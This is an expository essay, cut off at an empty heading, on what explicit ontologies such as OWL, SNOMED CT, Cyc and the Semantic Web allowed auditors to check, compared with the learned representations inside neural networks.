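# What the abandonment of explicit ontologies costs for auditing machine understanding

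## Explicit ontologies, learned representations and what it means to audit them

In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable statement of the classes of things in a domain, the relations between them and the rules they obey. A medical ontology might state that pneumonia is a kind of lung disease and that every lung disease affects a lung. People write these statements in a formal language, so a doctor can read and dispute them, and a program can work out what follows from them. Until the 1990s, most AI researchers assumed that machines would hold their knowledge as symbols and rules written by people.

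Most AI systems are now neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple arithmetic that learn their abilities from examples. What they learn is stored in millions or billions of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. They can do far more than rule-based programs could, but the doctor has no written rules to read. Auditing a machine's understanding means checking which concepts it works with and whether they are any good, and the switch from written statements to learned numbers has changed what such a check can involve.

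How much auditors lost in the switch from explicit ontologies to learned representations depends on how much they could check before it. This is not obvious, because errors can be surprisingly hard to find even in a readable ontology.

### A small ontology

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, illustrate the idea with an invented vocabulary of people and cities. Slightly extended, it has these parts:

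| Part | Example | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Person, City, Place | Things can be members of these groups |
| Subclass | City is a subclass of Place | Every city is a place |
| Relation | birthDate, birthPlace | Members of classes can have dates or other things attached to them |
| Domain | The domain of birthDate is Person | Whatever has a birth date is a person |
| Range | The range of birthPlace is Place | Whatever serves as a birthplace is a place |
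| Disjointness | Person and City are disjoint | Nothing is both a person and a city |

Ontology developers commonly write such statements in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. A database called a knowledge graph stores individual facts, such as "Dublin is a City", alongside the ontology.

A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from an ontology's statements and reports contradictions. Suppose someone tries to record the founding of Dublin by entering a birth date for it. The domain statement lets the reasoner derive that Dublin is a person. The graph already classifies Dublin as a city, and the disjointness statement rules out anything being both, so the reasoner reports a contradiction.

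Without the disjointness statement, the reasoner reports no error and infers that Dublin is a person because it has a birthday. A domain statement in OWL only licenses an inference about anything that has the property. It doesn't block invalid entries, although newcomers tend to expect it to. Whether the inference causes a contradiction depends on what else the ontology's developers remembered to state.

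### Two names for one mother

The rule that everyone has exactly one mother illustrates the difference between licensing a conclusion and keeping something out. Suppose a graph has two entries for a boy called Tom, one listing his mother as Anna and the other as Mrs Novak.

An OWL reasoner reports no error in this. OWL treats anything not stated as unknown and, as a separate convention, does not assume that different names refer to different things. Nobody has stated that Anna and Mrs Novak are different women, and Tom has at most one mother, so the reasoner derives that both names refer to the same person. Everything in the graph about either of them now holds of both. If Mrs Novak is a dentist and Anna comes from Lima, Tom's mother is a dentist from Lima. This is correct if two offices registered the same woman under different names, but if the second entry was a typing error, the reasoner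 has merged two different people.

A closed-world reading treats anything not stated as false or missing. The rule then becomes a constraint that the data must satisfy. A checking program counts the names, finds two where the rule allows one, and reports an error.

The two tools differ in the same way on the other half of the rule. If the graph has no mother for Tom, the OWL reasoner infers that he has one whose name hasn't been entered and reports no error, while the closed-world checker reports a missing entry.

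Some clashes are errors on either reading. If the graph had given Tom two birth dates, and the ontology had a rule that everyone has exactly one, the reasoner could not have merged them, because 3 May and 4 May are different days. Orzechowski and colleagues call this a "contradiction" and reserve "mismatch" for violations that appear only under the closed-world reading. Their example of a mismatch is an item with no recorded class. If Mary has a birth date but the graph doesn't state that she is a person, the closed-world checker reports a violation, while an OWL reasoner infers that she is a person.

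The open-world reading made sense for the web, where no publisher has all the facts and two sites will often use different names for one thing, but it made OWL a poor tool for checking whether data were complete and clean. As Orzechowski and colleagues recount, Motik and co-workers showed that OWL statements which look like integrity constraints do not act as checks under the standard semantics, and proposed formalising constraints separately. The World Wide Web Consortium later standardised the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) for such checks, and another language, ShEx, does a similar job. In SHACL, an author writes a "shape", for instance that every person in the data must have exactly one entry under mother, and a validator lists the violations. A shape is closer to a schema, which declares the fields or relations data may have and the type of value each takes, than to a theory of what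 a mother is.

When an ontology's statements are treated as constraints, a gap in the records counts as a fault, even if nothing is wrong in the world and nobody made a mistake entering the data. An ontology written for drawing conclusions may therefore flag a good deal of sound data when someone turns its statements into constraints. The 2026 experiment on the protein database UniProt measured how often this happens with the answers of AI agents. Somebody has to choose how to read the ontology before anyone can say whether the data fits it.

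### Consistent and wrong

Neither reading concerns whether the ontology is true. The clearest case is SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology that assigns codes to diagnoses, procedures, body structures and other clinical matters, and arranges them in a hierarchy of "is a" links. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, counted 370,014 concepts in its US edition of September 2023. Placing each concept by hand would invite mistakes, so SNOMED CT's authors write definitions and a reasoner computes the hierarchy from them. Baader, Schulz and colleagues, in *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, report that this computation takes less than a minute.

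Anatomy makes the definitions tricky. Repairing a heart valve is a kind of heart operation because the valve is part of the heart, but amputating a finger is not a kind of hand amputation, even though the finger is part of the hand. Ordinary medical language relies on the reader to know this difference, as Seyed, Rector and colleagues point out in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, but a formal definition has to state it.

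SNOMED CT's designers had chosen a deliberately weak logic, called EL, because it keeps reasoning fast. One of the things EL cannot express is that a part of a part is a part of the whole. The designers got round this by giving a body part three concepts: the entire hand, the parts of the hand, and "hand structure", which covers both. With "⊑" for "is a kind of", the concepts form a chain:

Entire finger ⊑ Finger structure ⊑ Part of hand ⊑ Hand structure ⊑ Part of upper limb ⊑ Upper limb structure

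An injury to the upper limb is any injury whose location is an upper limb structure. The chain runs from finger up to upper limb structure, so the reasoner correctly classifies finger injuries as injuries to the upper limb. An amputation of the upper limb should be any amputation whose location is the *entire* upper limb. That concept is not above the finger on the chain, so finger amputations are excluded. If a modeller mistakenly links the amputation to "upper limb structure", the reasoner infers that "amputation of finger" is a kind of "amputation of upper limb". Baader and colleagues give this misclassification as an example of what a link to the wrong concept can do. A hospital that searches its records for people who have lost an arm will then also get those who have lost a finger.

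The reasoner reports no contradiction because EL also cannot state that nothing is both A and B, and a set of statements in a language without any form of "not" can never contradict itself. A consistency check on SNOMED CT's definitions in that language would pass this error and every other one. Seyed and colleagues note that SNOMED CT lacked even the statement that an entire organ and a part of that organ are disjoint, which the three-concept scheme assumes.

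Baader and colleagues proposed removing this source of error by moving to a somewhat stronger logic with two relations, a location that passes from part to whole and an "exact location" that does not. Modellers would no longer have to maintain a discipline that one slip can break, but they could still choose the wrong relation.

In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) checked where the reasoner had placed concepts from a list of common clinical problems in the hierarchies. It had classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It had also left myocardial infarction (heart attack) out of ischemic heart disease, of which it is the textbook case. They concluded that the two applications they were working on could not rely on the hierarchies without significant changes.

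They advised starting with clinically important concepts and using clinical intuition to find errors, since people could notice errors that the reasoner could not. The reasoner was very useful after that. Most of the problems were systematic, because a flaw in one pattern of definition reappeared wherever modellers had used the pattern, and in many cases they could not have found the root cause without the reasoner. They then changed the suspected cause, recomputed the hierarchy and confirmed that it had only the intended effects. The work took less than three person-months. The same automated reasoning that had spread the errors also helped a small team trace them to their source, and it is hard to think of a learned system in which a team could do this.

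Repair has been slow and partial. Hao and colleagues reviewed 812 missing "is a" links that experts had confirmed in earlier studies, and found that 368 were no longer faults by September 2023. They took 407 of the remaining links, from two branches of the hierarchy, along with 48 links that an expert had judged wrong, and tested how these errors affected searches of the records of about seven million American patients. The missing links excluded patients who belonged in the results and the wrong links added patients who didn't, both to a statistically significant degree.

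### Representations that nobody wrote

Neural networks have no definitions to trace. A language model, for example, is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. It first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer then rewrites that list by multiplying and adding, with some influence from the lists for the other words, and the last layer converts the result into a probability for every possible next word. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the word that actually came next and slightly adjusts the multipliers, of which a large model has billions, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times on further stretches of text.

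Texts treat cities alike in many ways (people fly to them, mayors run them), so a model that predicts text well is likely to have activations for "Dublin" and "Lima" that share a pattern absent from those for "Tuesday". Such a pattern is a learned representation. It encodes something, but nobody has entered a class called City or declared what the pattern means.

Neural networks do not represent each concept with a single number of its own. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to work out the mechanisms inside networks, explains that single units respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, and that some work suggests one representation may stretch over several layers. The concepts may also differ from the ones a person would use. Image models have identified elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape,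 and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face did so using the Fourier transform, a method from signal analysis, and researchers understood only afterwards how it worked.

To look for a concept, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from another model's activations. To test for cities, they would collect sentences, label each by whether it mentions a city, record the model's activations on each, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about cities. But Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its success does not establish that the network uses the concept.

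### Four questions for an audit

Readable statements and learned numbers are so unlike that comparing them needs some common measure. Four questions serve for both.

*Inventory* is the set of concepts a system has. An auditor can read an ontology's full inventory from its file, because a concept missing from the file is missing from the ontology. A network has no such list. Probing finds only concepts that someone thought of beforehand and defined well enough to label examples, and a negative result may only mean that the probe was poor.

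*Consistency* means that the concepts don't contradict each other. This is the most distinctive advantage of explicit ontologies, because a reasoner can settle whether they are consistent for every consequence of every statement at once, including consequences nobody has thought of. The size of the advantage depends on the ontology's logic, and SNOMED CT's logic allowed none. An auditor can ask a language model related questions and compare the answers, but this tests only a sample of the model's behaviour.

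*Correctness* is whether the concepts fit the world. No reasoner can establish this, because the evidence lies outside the system, in clinics, registers and laboratories. A written ontology has the advantage that an expert can dispute a single statement. A network's answers can also be checked against the facts, but the fish example shows that they can be right while the underlying concept is wrong. The model names the animal correctly in photograph after photograph, and its error will show when somebody photographs a fish in the sea.

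The remaining question is whether the concepts determine what the system does. In a search through patient records with SNOMED CT they do, because the search collects every patient recorded under the chosen concept or any of its subtypes, so changing a link between concepts changes the result. In other settings, the program may hardly consult a good ontology, and including an ontology in a language model's instructions does not guarantee that the model will use it.

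*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature of the world: (1) the state carries information about the feature; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) exploiting it enables the system to behave, with respect to the feature, in a way that withstands small disturbances; and (4) the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether all four are necessary.

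Carrying information has a precise sense here, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain X is, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain X remains to someone who knows Y. Let X be whether a sentence mentions a city, and suppose that half of all sentences do, so H(X) is one bit. If the activations Y fully determine X, H(X|Y) is zero and they carry one bit about X. If they have no bearing on X, H(X|Y) equals H(X) and they carry none. A successful probe is evidence that the activations carry some information about X, which meets Yetman's first condition but does not address the other three.

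Yetman uses the example of a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock. A walker who steers by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Someone who holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still guided by it. Yetman therefore rejects the idea that a representation has to lead to success.

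A system can pass on any of the four questions and fail on another. For example, the misfiled amputation is false, even though it is in the inventory, contradicts nothing, and affects every search that uses it.

### McDermott's test

Long before language models, the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the question of use about ontology-like programs. His 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* criticized "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming parts of a program after the abilities programmers hoped they would have. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes at length a passage in which McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott wrote that the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still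 persuade anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, McDermott also spent three pages on the abuse of "is a", the link from which ontologies build their hierarchies.

His test for such links was to replace the names with meaningless symbols. A network of concepts might include IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), meaning that happiness is a state of mind. With the second term renamed, this becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "which looks much more dubious". The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, renames everything, to G1071(G1072, G1073). Once the English names are deleted, he writes, "they don't grow back", and nobody could tell whether the program concerned happiness or hamburgers.

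In the small ontology of people and cities, Person can be renamed G1, City G2, birthDate G3 and Dublin G4. The domain of G3 is then G1, G1 and G2 are disjoint, and G4 is a G2 that has a G3. The reasoner still detects the contradiction because it does not use the names, so an auditor can still check consistency. The auditor can also check use by changing a link and watching the output. But renaming prevents an audit of correctness, because a doctor reading a medical ontology with such labels could not object to the statement that G5 is a kind of G8.

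SNOMED CT in effect already runs on meaningless symbols. The concept for amebic infection is number 111910009, and the words beside the number are there for people. Yet those words have helped to repair the ontology. Several of the methods behind Hao and colleagues' list of missing links compare concept names with the hierarchy. One of them found that "phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein" was not filed under "phlebitis of tibial vein", a link that any reader of the two names would expect but that the definitions had not produced. McDermott was right that a name is no evidence of what a program understands, but it is evidence of what the program's authors meant, and an auditor can use that to find where the program departs from their meaning.

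In 1976, renaming the parts of a program affected how people read it but not how it ran. A language model takes names as input, and they alter what it computes, so renaming has become an experiment on the machine. The results so far are mixed. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports on models that had to work out, over several steps, how the state of a game develops from its formal rules. Across 35 games, disguising the symbols lowered performance only mildly, so the models did reasonably well on the test. Random strings did the least harm. Placeholders such as "term1" and "term2" did more, perhaps because they are easy to confuse with one another.

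*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports a less favourable result on a task where models predict the output of program code. Replacing the names in code doesn't change how it runs, but it lowered the models' accuracy, with a few exceptions. On the original code, models sometimes gave the correct answer to an older version of the problem instead of the current one, which suggests that familiar names can trigger recall of memorised material. The two tasks differ too much to support a general conclusion about language models, but they suggest that a model's fluency with named things doesn't show how much it depends on the names.

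McDermott's original complaint now also applies to the labels given to patterns that researchers extract from a trained network with tools such as sparse autoencoders. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many patterns whose automatic labels do not match what the patterns do.

### How far ontologies were abandoned

General-purpose AI did abandon explicit ontologies. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules dictated by specialists, often failed in situations their developers had not foreseen. Mitchell attributes this to a lack of common sense, the knowledge that specialists rely on without noticing and therefore never included in the rules. Statistical learning took over in the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks surged from about 2010, and symbolic methods lost favour among researchers. No leading chatbot is built around a list of classes that an outsider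 could inspect.

Biomedicine kept its ontologies and continued to build on them. By 2018 health-care providers in more than fifty countries were using SNOMED CT, according to *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, and the largest international network for observational health data has made it the standard vocabulary for diagnoses. Some researchers in language understanding also still use symbolic systems. *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (2025) considers replacing such a system with a language model trained to write its formal statements, but decides against it because large ontologies would require huge amounts of training data and change incrementally, which suits batch training poorly. People can also inspect and debug a symbolic system. The language model is used instead for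 supporting tasks, such as simplifying text before symbolic parsing.

The word "ontology" has even become fashionable in business. The commentary *Ontology Everywhere!* traces the revival from the data company Palantir to Microsoft, which added ontologies to its Fabric data platform in late 2025, and Databricks, which followed in June 2026. Microsoft promotes its version as a way for AI agents to reason "in the language of the business", but it is describing its own product. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2025) judged in December 2025 that the new tools were not yet in wide use, while Palantir's were more mature. A product can also be called an ontology without containing any disjointness statements or a reasoner to act on them, so McDermott's test is worth applying here too.

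Explicit ontologies have therefore been abandoned in some domains but not others. They survive where the domain is bounded, as with a hospital's codes or a company's orders, and where somebody pays to maintain them. They were abandoned where the domain was all common-sense knowledge, which Cyc, a project begun in 1984, set out to write down by hand.

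## Cyc: a hand-built store of common sense that could be read

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because he believed that machines could learn very little until they had the knowledge that people take for granted. The name comes from "encyclopedia". According to Davis's *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Lenat's team first planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles and the background knowledge needed to understand them, but the background knowledge became the project's main work. One example in Lenat's *CYC* (1995) is "You have to be awake to eat", which encyclopedias leave out because readers already know it.

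Lenat expected that about a million such statements, entered by hand, would be enough for Cyc to start collecting the rest by reading. By 1995 his team had entered roughly a million, using a vocabulary of about 100,000 concepts, after about a hundred person-years of work. Reading never replaced manual entry, and *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that people still checked every new statement by hand. Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about five dollars until 2010 and seventy cents after 2015, but the later ones may have been easier, such as business rules that customers already had in writing.

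### Writing down what everyone knows

To find common sense worth entering, Cyc's staff read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, but would take it to mean the barn if the sentence said "roof" instead. The ontologist would enter that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then generalise that animals have heads, that an animal normally has only one, and that two animals don't share one.

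The staff wrote these assertions in CycL, a logical language far more expressive than OWL or the logic of SNOMED CT. A CycL assertion can be about another assertion, or about what somebody believes or wants. A general rule can also replace a great many separate statements. A reasoner can only conclude that a moose is not a mouse if some statement separates the two, and separating the 10,000 most common kinds of living things one pair at a time would take something like a hundred million statements. Cyc's ontologists instead used the biologists' classification and added one rule, that any two groups are disjoint unless one is a subgroup of the other.

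Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. The team at first gave each one a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against an answer and uses further rules to choose between them, generally preferring the more specific argument. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, a Spaniard living in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc will conclude that Fred speaks Basque. Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, and a reader who knows this can reject the premise about Vitoria and keep the others.

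Cyc also divides its assertions among contexts, which its developers call microtheories. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world context. People can usually see each other's noses, but nobody can see anything in the context of total darkness. An assertion holds only under the assumptions of its own context, so these pairs don't contradict each other. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and assertions had to agree only with others in the same context.

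A software tool warned ontologists when a new assertion appeared to contradict an old one. They then worked out when each assertion held, for instance in which years, and filed the two in separate contexts. This is often the right repair, but if one of the assertions is false, moving it to its own context stops the warning without correcting the error.

### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus work through an inference about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc needs six rules of thumb to answer it, one of which is that people love their children:

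(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, any person who has a child loves that child.

The reasoner starts from the opposite of the conclusion, that the parent is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction. It combines statements by unification, which means filling in their variables so that part of one matches part of another. The rule that a daughter is one of a person's children unifies with the rule above to give "people love their daughters". Filling in the two people in the story gives the first line of this chain:

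| Step | Conclusion | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent loves the girl | A daughter is one of a person's children; people love their children |
| 2 | The parent knows that the girl is walking | Whoever sees an event knows who is doing what |
| 3 | The girl has accomplished something significant | A first step is a significant accomplishment; she has never walked before |
| 4 | The parent is happy | Steps 1 to 3; people are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant |
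| 5 | The parent is smiling | People smile when something makes them happy |

Step 5 contradicts the starting assumption, so the reasoner rejects the assumption and the answer is yes. If a user asks why, Cyc prints the chain, with the origin of every fact and rule in it.

The proof would still hold after the renaming in McDermott's test, but with the names in place an auditor can dispute the premises one at a time. For example, the parent can see who is walking, but none of the six rules establishes that the parent knows the girl has never walked before. A father who has just come home from six months at sea might not know that he is watching her first step. An ontologist could close this gap by adding one condition.

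It is harder to tell from Cyc's printout how much confidence a long argument deserves. Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. If an argument depends on a hundred rules that each hold in 99 percent of cases, and their exceptions are independent, all the rules will hold together only about 37 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can end in error. Because Cyc mostly did without numbers for certainty, its printout listed the rules but seldom showed how likely they were to hold.

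### Pratt's questions

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a list of questions. According to Stanford Magazine, he was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc, and he came away thinking that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of their billing. Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a post to a mailing list, summarises Pratt's report:

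| What Cyc had | What it lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger; people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Finney attributed all of these failures to facts that nobody had entered. In a readable system, developers can confirm such a diagnosis by looking for the missing statement, and they can also see how much adding it would fix. Cyc had no rule that food and drink normally exclude each other. Adding one would let it conclude that bread is not a drink, and likewise for every other food in the system, whereas adding that the sky is blue would supply only the colour of the sky. Finney's impression from the report was that few of Cyc's facts had far-reaching consequences.

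Missing knowledge could also lead to wrong answers. Liu recounts an early case in which Cyc inferred that a melted bronze statue would still be a statue. The staff had entered that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and Cyc had extended this to the statue. Nobody had thought to enter that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

Developers could trace a failure like this once somebody noticed it, but they couldn't learn from the trace how many others remained. Pratt hardly used his prepared list of questions because they were so obviously beyond Cyc's abilities.

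Cyc did much better when a test supplied the knowledge. In 1998 the Pentagon gave the developers of Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of specialised data to encode, then asked complicated strategic questions. By the company's own account, which Finney's post quotes, Cyc scored higher than all the others put together. Finney thought this fitted Pratt's experience, because Cyc was very good at combining facts that people had entered, and here they had just entered the relevant ones.

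### A readable system with few readers

Finney found no sign that the company had invited another outsider to analyse Cyc after Pratt. Others had trouble getting access to it. Cyc was free in 1994, but Goetz and Sandvik (1994) mention in a newsgroup discussion that users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and that the developers turned away anyone whose security they considered too weak.

Cycorp, which took over the project in 1995, later released parts of Cyc. The last version of OpenCyc, from 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of them about which class belongs under which. ResearchCyc, which researchers could license, had 500,000 concepts and five million facts. Liu found that Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and had taken most of its public documentation offline by then. Davis notes that even with a licence, newcomers found Cyc hard to use and its internals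 harder still to inspect, so any serious evaluation depended on Cycorp's cooperation.

In 2020, outsiders could examine Cyc indirectly through CycIC, a set of questions generated from it to test the common sense of other AI systems. Davis (2020) examined the patterns behind these questions in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*. In one, Duke bets Ginger that no strawberry crab is a lake, and the system must pick the winner. The two categories are disjoint in nearly every question of this type, so a system can answer correctly without any information about crabs. Davis concluded that Cyc had a huge taxonomy and "a random collection of inference techniques".

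Some of the questions were wrong. One pattern asks which part of a car must be in order if the car has just passed its inspection. Davis objects that a broken window, a cracked headlight, a broken muffler or a missing front bumper would each make a car fail. All three examples he prints offer two of these parts as options, although each question calls for a single answer. Someone inside Cycorp could have looked up the rule responsible, but an outsider can't tell from the questions alone whether the mistake is in Cyc's assertions or in the program that turned them into questions.

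### Is a readable system easier to trust?

Lenat wrote his last defence of Cyc with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, the year he died. They argue that a trustworthy AI system must be able to answer one "why?" after another until it reaches basic facts, and to give the source of each. They give the contrasting example of a doctor who asked ChatGPT for a reference and got a convincing citation to an article that did not exist. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the blunders in the paper are weaker evidence now, but the argument about explanation doesn't depend on how often a chatbot is wrong. Cyc's printout lists the assertions from which it derived the answer, while a language model's account of its reasoning is itself generated text, which may not match how the model arrived at the answer.

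Lenat and Marcus's best example comes from a project that Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic carried out for the US National Library of Medicine. Databases of patients' genomes yielded many statistical links between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. One chain ran from a mutation through a nearby gene, its protein and a chemical reaction to a disturbance in the breakdown of bone, and so to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could look up in the records. Such a prediction gives an auditor something to test besides the final answer. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of the chains passed such tests.

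One objection is that there is little to oversee in a readable system that cannot do the task. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge was often too narrow, that the system was often too slow, and that chatbots handled ordinary language better. Their example of the smiling parent begins after a person has translated the story into logic, and that translation is arguably the hardest part.

They propose giving that part to a language model. When GPT-3, an early model, translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain day into CycL, the result looked almost right at first. But it made the date the subject of the touching and left out the "you" in the question. The Cyc team could identify each mistake because every term in CycL has a declared use. Somebody still needs to read the translation in a combined system, since even a flawless, well-documented proof answers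 the wrong question if the translation is bad.

Cyc had paying customers, and Davis reasons that they must have been fairly satisfied, since they had funded it for thirty years. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a version for the Cleveland Clinic that would find patients for clinical studies and give a chain of reasoning for each one it selected. A doctor can check such a chain against the patient's file, so Lenat and Marcus's argument is convincing for this kind of work, but it is weak as a case for general AI. The known commercial uses, according to Liu, were jobs that ordinary expert systems and database companies also did, and there is still no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

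### Cyc on the four audit questions

An auditor with access to the files could read Cyc's whole inventory of concepts, but would have had difficulty judging what it lacked. Davis separates precision, the share of Cyc's assertions that are true, from recall, the share of common sense that Cyc contains. Precision is easy to estimate from a sample. Estimating recall requires a list of everything that counts as common sense, which nobody has, so even an auditor with full access would have had to test Cyc with questions, much as Pratt did. Access would still help the auditor sort Cyc's failures by cause. Davis distinguishes missing knowledge from cases where the knowledge is present but the reasoner's techniques are too weak, the search takes too long, or a wrong answer wins out.

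Correctness was probably Cyc's strongest point. Davis presumes that precision was close to 100 percent because people had written the assertions by hand, though he had no measurements. He suspects a kind of error that would be hard to spot, in which two ontologists use the same symbol in slightly different senses. Each assertion is true as its author meant it, but the reasoner draws a false conclusion from the pair. A familiar English name on the symbol makes the mismatch easier to overlook, since both ontologists and the auditor will assume they know what it means.

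On consistency, Cyc had almost the opposite problem to SNOMED CT, whose logic is too weak to express a contradiction. CycL can express contradictions of every sort, but no program can be sure of finding them all. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the team had given up completeness of inference, the guarantee that a reasoner will find everything that follows, for expressiveness and speed. Cyc came to depend on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one type of problem, with a general theorem prover as the last resort. The theorem prover ran out of time on over a million queries in a row, and around 2013 the team switched it off. The only effect Lenat noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Even if Cyc reported no contradiction among its assertions, its reasoners could have missed one.

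Checking other people's data was more manageable. Lenat described a working prototype that looked for violations of common sense in databases, such as employees recorded as hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. He gave no figures for how many errors it caught or how often it flagged correct records.

Cyc's printed chain of reasoning is unusually direct evidence of what knowledge it used, because it records which assertions went into an answer. Lenat could therefore say, in a 2019 talk reported by Liu, that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the Cleveland Clinic's queries had been in the system before the project began. If so, Cyc's general store of knowledge contributed substantially to its answers. Liu also quotes former employees who said that much of Cyc's output on customer projects came from algorithms programmers had written by hand for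 the purpose, sometimes the night before a demonstration. Liu calls these accounts unverified. An auditor with access to Cyc could have tested both versions by removing the general assertions and rerunning the queries.

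## Linked data and schema.org: published meanings that few enforced

Ramanathan Guha, one of Cyc's main developers, left the project in the mid-1990s to work on web technology. He helped design the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which breaks knowledge into three-part statements, such as "Dublin – is located in – Ireland". *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) compares RDF's structure to a simplified version of Cyc's language. RDF became the basis of the Semantic Web, a plan by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, for online data that programs could interpret and reason with. The Semantic Web depended on anyone who ran a website to write its statements, work that Cyc had paid ontologists to do.

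### Proofs and an "Oh, yeah?" button

Berners-Lee (1998), in *Semantic Web Road map*, planned the Semantic Web in layers, with RDF statements at the bottom. Above them, schemas would allow simple checks, such as whether the name on a driving licence is that of a person rather than a model of car. A logical layer would connect the vocabularies, the small ontologies in which publishers declare their terms. If one library lists an "author" and another a "creator", a rule linking the two terms lets a program search both catalogues.

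The upper layers were for proof and trust. Finding a proof can be intractable, but checking one is easy, so Berners-Lee left it to the person making a request to find the proof. Someone asking for a club's members-only page might send a proof that the club's secretary lists her as a member and that members may read the page. The server would check that each conclusion followed from earlier statements. It would also confirm who had made the initial statements by checking their digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

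In a 1996 interview, reprinted in MIT Technology Review's *Click "Oh yeah?"* (2005), Berners-Lee proposed that browsers have a button labelled "Oh, yeah?" for readers who doubted a page. The browser would request evidence of who had written the page, and the server could return an argument for believing it. Slate's *The Button That Could Have Changed the Internet* (2022) describes how this might have worked for an online shop. The browser might find that the seller's bank endorsed the shop and that the reader's bank endorsed the seller's bank, or it might find no reason to believe the page.

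Slate points out that the button would have measured credibility, not truth, and that two readers could have got different answers because they trusted different people. Still, an auditor could have traced the endorsements to whoever signed them. Cyc also printed the grounds for its conclusions, but they all came from one company's files, which few outsiders could open.

### The parts that exist

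*Unrethinking the Semantic Web* (Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, 2026), co-written by two of Berners-Lee's early collaborators, reviews what came of the plan. It lists a long series of standards: RDF by 1999, OWL in 2004, the query language SPARQL in 2008, and the constraint languages SHACL and ShEx in 2017. The lower layers of the road map therefore exist, and plenty of data uses them. DBpedia, for example, publishes RDF statements extracted from Wikipedia. People call such data "linked data" when it also refers to things described on other sites.

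The upper layers are much less developed. The same RDF statements can appear in many orders, so a program has to put them into a standard form before it can sign them reliably. A standard for doing this arrived in 2024, 26 years after the road map. Browsers never got the button, and no common language for proofs was standardized. Hogan, Lassila and Hendler still list software agents that can "verify and explain their workings" among the missing pieces.

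In Cybercultural's *My Interview With Tim Berners-Lee, June 2009*, Berners-Lee said that people who published linked data tended to use only a subset of OWL.

### Undefined terms and impossible people

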